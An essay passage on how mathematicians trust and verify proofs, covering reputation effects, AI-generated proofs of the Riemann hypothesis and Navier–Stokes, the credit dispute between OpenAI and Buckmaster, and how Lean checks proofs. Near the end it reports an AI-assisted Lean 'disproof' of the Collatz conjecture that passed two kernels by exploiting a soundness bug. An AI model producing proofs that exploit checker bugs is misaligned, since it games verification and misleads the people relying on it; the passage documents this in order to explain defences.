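The reviewer's judgement was sound by the standard above, because it relied on the problem's record and was presented as an estimate. The letter also explained that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for a subtle error. The advice to use Lean made the letter much more useful to Fukui, though no more accurate.

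### What Vakil said about the Masullo draft

On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. The draft proposed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, was about to chair a long meeting and wrote in a hurry. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to announce the proof once enough people had read it.

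*Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), a short blog post, contains several statements that a reader could take as an endorsement. Vakil says that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been looking closely at the draft for months and had given extensive feedback, which Masullo was still working into the text. Vakil also says that the work used no AI, that he has "great faith in Brian's judgement", and that the proof is "so far looking good".

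So Vakil vouched for Conrad as a judge, for the months Conrad had spent on the draft, and for the draft's human origin. He called it a "proposed proof", wrote "I really hope it works", and asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps. He did not say that the proof was correct, that he had checked it himself, or that Conrad had finished and found it correct. "So far looking good" is a plausibility judgement, and it appears to rest on Conrad's reading.

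About eight hours later, Vakil wrote in an update that several people had contacted him about problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of different AI models (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He said these problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof, according to IANS (2026). Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision" (quoted in Number 10, *Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

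The evidence does not show that AI found in hours what a specialist had missed in months. Masullo was still working through Conrad's comments, so Conrad may already have known about some of the problems. Someone also has to check the reported errors, since an AI system can write a convincing objection to a correct step as easily as a convincing proof of a wrong one. But a report that names a particular step is far more useful than a general doubt about long proofs of famous conjectures, because any specialist can check that step.

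Vakil had much better information about this draft than the magic-square reviewer had about Fukui's paper, because a specialist had been reading it. His optimism was reasonable, and he was open about what it depended on. But he could offer readers only a hope, because he had to comment before Conrad had finished.

Alpöge's announcement the same day would have been unconvincing on appearance alone. He outlined his approach in a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed that the proof was correct.

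## When a name stands in for a check

Alpöge's note came with Lean code that others could run. When a proof comes without code and would take months to read, people look at who wrote it.

Trusting a result based on its author's name can be sensible, because an author's reputation, like an AI system's scores in First Proof, is evidence about the next result. Reputation replaces a check when people who could have looked for an error trust the name instead.

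Suppose that 98% of an author's theorems are right, and that everyone who could check a new one relies on this record instead. Each person's choice is reasonable, but the two wrong theorems in every hundred will stay in the literature. The author's record also becomes less informative, because an unchecked theorem looks the same as a correct one.

### Experiments with authors' names

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to describe how famous scientists tend to get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. He also retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name went missing from a paper he had sent to the British Association. Its committee turned the paper down as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who the author was.

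Merton thought the effect also had some benefits. Scientists can't read everything, and a famous name may get an important paper noticed sooner. So a name can influence both how many people look at a result and how kindly they judge it.

For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua, Kerschbamer and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to referee a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some invitations named only Smith, some named only Inoua and some named nobody. About 39% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review the paper, compared with about 29% of those who saw Inoua's.

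Referees whose invitation had named nobody then received the same paper in one of three versions:

| Author shown on the paper | Referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

Some of this difference could be reasonable. A referee who can't tell whether an odd assumption is a blunder or a clever simplification may fairly give a Nobel laureate the benefit of the doubt. But the editor usually knows who wrote the paper and wants the referee to assess its contents. If the referee's verdict partly reflects the name, the editor ends up counting the name twice. The experiment can't show which referees were right, since there is no agreed answer to whether a finance paper deserves publication.

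An expert's name can make an argument more persuasive even in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't. *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when they saw an expert's name on it than when they saw no name. The experiments used an argument by Timothy Gowers that a million 7s in a row probably occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π, because the digits seem to behave like random ones and a random sequence would eventually contain such a run.

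Gowers's argument is a good reason to believe the claim, but it is not a proof. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that a name makes a difference only when readers are already unsure about an argument's status. A near-specialist, who is unsure about many of the steps, is therefore more likely to be swayed by a name than a specialist who can see that every step works.

### Voevodsky's errors and Mochizuki's proof

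In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described how other mathematicians had trusted his name. A paper he wrote in 1993 contained a false lemma, but several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing. Voevodsky found the error only in 1999–2000, when he was lecturing on the material and the mathematician Pierre Deligne was checking every step.

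Greiffenhagen's editors trusted later use more than refereeing, but years of use had not exposed this error. Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications. The results built on the false lemma were therefore sound, and nobody ran into a contradiction that would have made them recheck it.

The other mistake lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the main theorem of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where their proof went wrong, so the error might have been in the counterexample. Voevodsky believed his proof until 2013. By his account, other mathematicians avoided the theorem but nobody challenged him, because he and Kapranov had strong reputations by then. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles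 arguments known to be right. He spent much of his later career on checking proofs by computer.

By contrast, Shinichi Mochizuki's reputation led number theorists to organise workshops to try to understand his work, which they would hardly have done for a stranger. A mathematician at Kyoto University, he had settled a well-known conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in the 1990s. In 2012 he posted four papers, totalling more than 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c, and limits how often all three can be built from high powers of small primes. The papers used concepts that he had largely invented himself.

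In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki. They concluded that there was no proof, because of a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. In 2021 a journal published by his own institute printed the papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but had stood aside from the decision. Most number theorists still do not accept the proof.

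Mochizuki's eminence and a refereed publication were not enough to persuade the field that his proof was correct. People did examine the proof because of his name, and they objected to a particular step. Many mathematicians who reject the proof have not read it and are trusting Scholze, who is at least as eminent. But they are not relying on his name alone, because he and Stix published their objection and other specialists can examine it.

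### OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems

A laboratory's name is harder to use as evidence than an author's, because each announcement may come from different people using different methods. OpenAI's announcements about mathematics are an example.

In October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke posted that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". The solutions were in existing papers. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", as Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) recounts. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

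The claim was wrong because the results were not new, so nobody had to find an error in a proof to refute it. One message to Bloom beforehand would have prevented the mistake. People who repeated the claim were relying on Weil's position at OpenAI, and Weil seems to have treated a label on a website as a thorough search of the literature. The work was still useful, since mathematicians learned that ten problems on the list already had answers.

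Seven months later, OpenAI had outside experts check the unit distance proof before announcing it, and the proof was correct. A proof that Daniel Litt has checked is more reliable than an executive's post, even if both come from OpenAI. Judging the company's next claim by its record of one failure and one success would ignore that difference.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes, for an answer to whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, posted on September 8, 2026, presents a proof that this can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that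 shrinks as it speeds up. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

OpenAI executives also presented the result on a call with reporters and put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Reports differ on whether a proof was available. That evening Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, wrote that the company had not published one. But The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), published more than an hour earlier, mentioned a detailed proof. Stan cited the Axios report of the call, which may explain the discrepancy. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*,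 noted the next day that OpenAI had posted the paper and the Lean code together. Reporters may therefore have had to take the company's word for a few hours at most.

The paper has 166 pages and the code has 616,000 lines, so the experts who commented that day could not have read it all. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, as saying he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". He was an ideal person to judge whether the announced theorem was the one the institute had asked for, but his remark does not show whether he had looked at the proof.

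Two people who knew the method well were more cautious. Diego Córdoba had developed it with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and their work was the basis for both OpenAI's proof and a rival project by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us," Córdoba told Howlett (2026) in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster also began his praise with "if". He had heard about OpenAI's result before the announcement but had not seen the proof.

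Commentators further from the problem were often less careful. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the result "an incredible accomplishment to say the least" and, a few sentences later, admitted to still trying to understand what had happened. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said on September 10 that a major problem "may finally have been resolved", but joined in "admiration and celebration of this achievement".

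Quanta Magazine and Howlett both gave the Lean check as the main reason to believe the proof. On the first day, though, most readers knew about that check only from OpenAI's announcement, so they were still relying on the company's name, but for the smaller claim that Lean had accepted the code. It was reasonable to trust OpenAI on this, because anyone could run the code once it was public, and a false claim would have humiliated the company within days. Believing the claim therefore took much less trust in OpenAI than believing a proof that nobody could test.

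Other readers judged the result by OpenAI's behaviour and drew the wrong conclusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took the company's statement that it would not claim the prize as a sign that it doubted whether the proof met the prize's criteria, and pointed to the outside force as the likely weakness. But the official description lists four statements, any of which would settle the problem, and the proof establishes the two that allow a smooth force.

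The Clay Institute gives little weight to names. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the institute will consider a proof only after an approved outlet has published it, at least two years of scrutiny have passed and mathematicians have broadly accepted it. A proof with the same history as Mochizuki's would meet the publication requirement but not the requirement of broad acceptance.

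### Believing 166 pages without understanding them

The proof is correct, so people who trusted the announcement were not misled about the theorem. Two weeks later, mathematicians were confident the proof was correct, but many had learned almost nothing from the paper. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

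Their confidence came mainly from the Lean code, which is a much better reason to believe the theorem than OpenAI's name. But the paper's 166 pages do not match the code exactly, so a mathematician who believes the theorem has no particular reason to rely on a lemma halfway through.

In the essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Gamburd (2026) treats this as a historic break, writing that for three centuries, with a handful of contested exceptions, what mathematics certified was the same as what a human mathematician understood. Voevodsky's lemma is hard to fit into this history. Mathematicians accepted it for years, but it was false, so their acceptance cannot have come from understanding why it was true. The new part seems to be that mathematicians can now be almost certain of a theorem whose published proof nobody is known to have read in full.

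Gamburd's comparison with the rival project is more persuasive. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's work to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. AI had helped produce that proof too, and Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". But the two had spent weeks working to understand it.

### The dispute over credit

Lean cannot show where an idea came from. On that question, readers had to depend on what Buckmaster and OpenAI said.

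Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been collaborating privately for a year, using tools that included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down under a smooth force. Rumours spread that someone at Anthropic had solved a major problem. On September 6 OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had proved the corresponding result for Navier–Stokes.

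The word "forced" alarmed him. He knew of almost nobody else taking that route, and did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, so he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He says he got no answer.

According to Buckmaster, OpenAI offered to let him write the Navier–Stokes paper alone, acknowledging that its model had solved the problem. He says Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster declined. When he said he might go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" He adds that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

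OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort on September 1, but says it understood only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. At a press briefing, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

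Some of OpenAI's account makes the coincidence less suspicious. The company had assigned all four official versions of the problem to different groups of agents, so some groups were looking at forced flows from the start. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's paper cites their work. The agents also solved the Euler problem for flows with no outside force, which is a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. None of this answers the question about training data, and outsiders can't inspect the training. Buckmaster later told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" had known more than they let on, though "they" could mean the agents.

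The dispute also shows that early statements about human involvement may be unreliable. Buckmaster writes that Bubeck had told Alpöge the model needed "very little human input". During the calls it emerged that a whole team had worked on the problem and had first set the model easier ones. OpenAI openly says in its published account that its staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Someone who had vouched on September 6 that the model worked almost alone would have been repeating a description that no longer held by the end of that afternoon.

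### The same files from a stranger

If an unknown author with no university post had uploaded the same 166 pages and Lean code on September 8, the files would have been just as correct, but no one might have run the code.

A slightly similar case had already occurred around the end of 2025, when David Budden claimed to have a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Members of a Lean forum discussed the claim in a thread started by Freeman (2026), *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician well known for his work with Lean, wrote that Budden had once been associated with Google's DeepMind, which was known to be working on the problem. This connection gave the claim "some extra credence" at first, but only for a few hours. Buzzard considered the matter over on the first day, when Budden posted Lean code that did not compile.

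Budden had gotten a hearing because of the name, but lost it over the code. Forum members still kept looking into related matters, partly for fun. They examined a public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem that Budden said he was using. It was so badly stated that one of them "solved" it the same night. People like this would probably be the first to run a stranger's files. Famous mathematicians would be harder to interest. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, wrote in the thread that he refused to engage with such claims on Twitter and ignored journalists who asked about them.

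The code would matter much more to a stranger than to OpenAI, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unknown author's claim to have solved a Millennium problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and a leading laboratory's has a 1 in 2 chance. Reading a paper like this takes a specialist 500 hours. Checking a Lean file takes half an hour on average, because most wrong ones fail immediately. The table gives the expected hours of work per correct proof found.

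| Method | Unknown authors | Leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the papers | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Running the code and comparing the statement | 500 | 1 |

No field could spend 500,000 hours to find one correct paper, so specialists are right to leave most strangers' proofs unread, even though they will occasionally miss a good one. A few volunteers could manage 500 hours. If the stranger's code passed, and experts agreed that it stated the right theorem, the author's name would soon stop mattering to anyone asking whether the result was true.

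Before anyone ran the code, it would still be reasonable to doubt the stranger more than OpenAI. NPR estimated that the computing for Navier–Stokes alone cost around $6–10 million, which few private individuals could pay. A laboratory's name is evidence that it had the means to find such a proof, and also evidence of how often its claims are right.

Jason Rute, another member of the forum, expected the Lean community to quickly examine any claimed solution of a Millennium problem and work out whether it was real mathematics or a trick. He was more worried about "the little theorems", which don't attract that attention. Years might pass before anyone runs a stranger's Lean proof of a minor lemma, even if running it takes only minutes.

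## How a machine-checked proof lets non-specialists vouch

A proof assistant gives the same result for a file no matter who runs it, so an expert who can't follow a proof can still check it herself and vouch for the theorem on that basis. Mathematicians began working this way partly because some proofs had become more than referees could check.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years. They reported that they were "99% certain" it was right but could not check all the computations, and the main paper appeared in 2005 with that caveat.

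By then Hales had started a project to produce a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. The project finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the proof took about 20 person-years and was 500,000 lines long. Few theorems justified that much labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

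### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write down both theorems and proofs. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with about the smallest possible example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The formal statement is `1 + 1 = 2`, and the proof, which comes after `:=`, is `rfl`. This is short for reflexivity and means that both sides come to the same value when worked out. Lean's kernel works out 1 + 1, checks that the result matches the 2 on the right, and accepts the proof. If the statement were `1 + 1 = 3`, the kernel would reject the proof because 2 and 3 don't match.

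Most proofs need more than arithmetic. Let P and Q be any two statements, and take the theorem that if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair that consists of a proof of P and a proof of Q. To prove the theorem, someone has to supply a rule that turns any such pair into a pair in the opposite order:

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

This expression, an example of a proof term, takes a pair h and returns its second part followed by its first. The kernel checks that the second part of h is a proof of Q and that the first part is a proof of P, as the theorem requires. If the parts had not been swapped, the kernel would find a proof of P where the theorem requires a proof of Q, and would reject the term. The check is the same whatever P and Q are about.

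The proof term for a research theorem can be enormous, and people rarely write one by hand. Instead, a person or an AI system writes a script of commands, which other parts of Lean turn into a term. Nobody has to trust the script, its author or those other parts, because the kernel checks the finished term. Subramanian's MIT course notes, *Lecture 14* (2026), describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

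Every proof also starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard ones, the first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows picking an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows treating related objects as equal. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem. The list will show if an author has left a gap or assumed the conclusion as an extra axiom.

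Theorems about prime numbers or curves need definitions too, and these usually come from Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. It holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has checked.

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs, so other people have written their own. One of the best known is nanoda, by Chris Bailey. Anyone can export a proof from Lean as plain data and run these other kernels on it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers on a public site that compares them.

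### Buzzard's four questions

Someone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean" still needs to know what Lean checked and who has confirmed it. In a 2026 post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Kevin Buzzard suggested four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. He wrote it a month after OpenAI's October release, in which many of the papers came with such code.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the announcement. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read it. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Lean accepts the code as well-formed, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly, but other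 statements take far longer to read. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

The next step is to check that the code compiles, which means running Lean on all the files and seeing that it reports no errors. This mostly takes a big enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem since 2024 and could easily have given an informed opinion, but he told the company he could make no claims about its work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

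Code that compiles may still not prove the statement people think they have read, for example because a file deep in the archive redefines one of the words. Buzzard's third question is therefore whether the code proves that exact statement. Torres lists the tool he recommends for this, a program called comparator. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem using only trusted definitions, and comparator checks that the theorem in the archive is the same one.

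The last thing to check is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Comparator's "paranoid" mode tests for this by running the proof through several other kernels.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with comparator. It also warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they meant.

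Only the question about meaning requires knowledge of the theorem's subject. Someone who can use Lean and has access to a large computer can answer the other three.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consisted of the four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. He chose not to post a written-out version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, so nobody could vouch for the proof by having followed it.

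The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib already had a one-line statement of it: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

People had examined that line carefully long before Alpöge needed it. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produced one there that nobody had chosen. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem this could cause in an early version of the statement. If the value had been zero, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and Mathlib's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to the actual conjecture. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about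 −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, and went through Buzzard's questions one by one. Much of the detail is in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

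| Check | Who did it | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement means the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory, before the proof existed | Number theory and Lean |
| All 175,187 files compile | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others | Using Lean on a large computer |
| The proof uses only the three standard axioms | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Reading a short list |
| The theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement | Sutherland and others in the Lean community, with two separate tools | Enough Lean to write the challenge file |
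| Lean's kernel accepts every file when run again | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Running a program |
| Other kernels accept the proof | Sutherland with three kernels, Rubinstein with one, and others | Running a program (writing a kernel takes expertise in logic) |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo are number theorists, and Sutherland edits a number theory journal, but most of what they did here required no number theory. According to Torres, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, who is not a number theorist, was one of the first people to compile the code, and his result was worth as much as theirs.

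In their statement, the communities express "full confidence" that the proof is correct and say they look forward to other mathematicians explaining its new ideas. They vouched as experts in checking proofs. Daniel Litt had vouched for the unit distance proof because he understood why it worked, but no one who certified the Riemann proof claimed that kind of understanding.

Sutherland also published the runs that ran into problems. Two kernels, in the versions that came with Lean, returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Another timed out on five files and accepted them after he raised its time limit. None of these runs rejected the proof, and a newer version of one of the first two kernels accepted all of it. Experts who tell a reporter that a proof "looks right" seldom describe their checks in this much detail.

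Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who does not work on number theory, could use these results as well as anyone. On the day of the release, he gave his blog post a cautious headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Torres reports that Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, and that he added news of the certification the next day.

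### What another run adds

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files, but their checks were not independent, because they all used the same method, as in Barnett's chicken example: they ran the same program on the same files. The repeated runs mainly rule out a faulty computer or a false report. Checking the proof with a different kernel adds more, because a wrong proof would have to get past that kernel too.

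A more serious reason for doubt is that Claude helped both to write the proof and to check it. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude also wrote one of the kernels, con-leche, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner.

This is unlikely to matter. Nanoda, which Bailey wrote, also accepted the full proof. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, so anyone who distrusts Claude can repeat the checks without it.

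The geometer from the tiling example could do this herself. The download is 7.7 gigabytes, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, but a machine with that much is easy to rent. The check took less than four minutes on Sutherland's machine. She could then say, "I ran con-leche on the exported proof, and it accepted it as a proof of Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis." This is verification because a wrong proof would almost certainly have failed the check, and it does not depend on how much number theory she knows.

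She would still rely on other people for the definition of the zeta function. Fukui describes how Sutherland reduced this dependence by linking the theorem to two older results, by Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias, which other people had already formalised. These show that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to inequalities about the divisors of whole numbers. Someone unsure about Lean's definition of the zeta function can read those inequalities instead.

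### A proof with a certificate and human readers

In the same month, experts had both kinds of evidence for another AI proof. A quantum computer can sometimes answer a question about a long string of bits after reading far fewer of them than an ordinary computer would need to. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that would limit this advantage. It concerns polynomials in many variables, each of which is 0 or 1, whose values always lie between 0 and 1 and vary by a reasonable amount. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial has low degree, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on its value.

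They had shown that, if this were true, an ordinary computer could tackle a yes-or-no question about random bits by finding the most influential bit, reading it, and repeating until the answer was nearly settled. On most inputs, it would not need enormously more reads than a quantum computer. As Swayne (2026) puts it in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, exponential savings in reading require structure in the input.

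In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system had found on the third day of work, using an Anthropic model that is not public. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson checked the argument and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Halverson had helped lead the project, so his check was not independent.

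The best human evidence comes from four computer scientists who had earlier proved a special case. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the argument in four main steps and related each to earlier work. They accepted weaker numbers than the original to make the proof clearer. Reworking the proof this way is good evidence that they checked it, as it was with the shortened unit distance proof. They state that neither company paid them and that they used Anthropic's public models to help prepare the paper.

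Aaronson's endorsement is a model of how to vouch for a proof from outside the specialism. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he says that he has not yet understood the proof and is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believes the proof because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone over it and understood it. Readers can see that his endorsement is not a further check, and where to look for the checks that other people made. He had reason to be careful, since in 2019 he had written about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

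Human review and the kernel's check catch different errors. The kernel would catch a subtle error in a long calculation that human readers may miss. It would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, but people who had worked on the conjecture for years would probably notice the difference. The work that went into Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis gave similar protection against proving the wrong theorem, but most theorems have no formal statement that experts vetted in advance.

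A certificate also cannot show what a theorem means for the rest of a field. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, wrote on X that the new proof had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". Aaronson, who had the expertise to judge this, replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example.

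### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean and nanoda, another proof checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong.

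De Moura (2026) explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When someone defines a new type, the kernel is supposed to check every part of the definition. For one unusual kind of definition, it dropped a part before checking it, so an author could put nonsense there and use it to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression in Kumar's file. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

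Comparator would not have helped, because the bug worked even against that tool, according to the release note for the fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI-written file in 1,000 contains a wrong proof that happens to get past Lean's kernel, and that a second kernel would reject 95% of these. Then one file in 20,000 would contain a wrong proof that gets past both. But if someone designs a wrong proof to exploit bugs in both kernels, the second adds no protection. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

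In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the incident to question whether independent checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared them to a spare car that is towed everywhere and breaks down at the same moment as the first. Two days later, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, had some evidence against this view. An AI system that specialises in security had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

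Lean's developers then backed one kernel, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. A programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz file would have made that proof fail. De Moura acknowledges that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler. A wrong proof would now have to exploit similar faults in both con-leche and the translated kernel, con-ron. Lean began shipping the two kernels in October, five weeks before the Riemann proof, and both accepted it.

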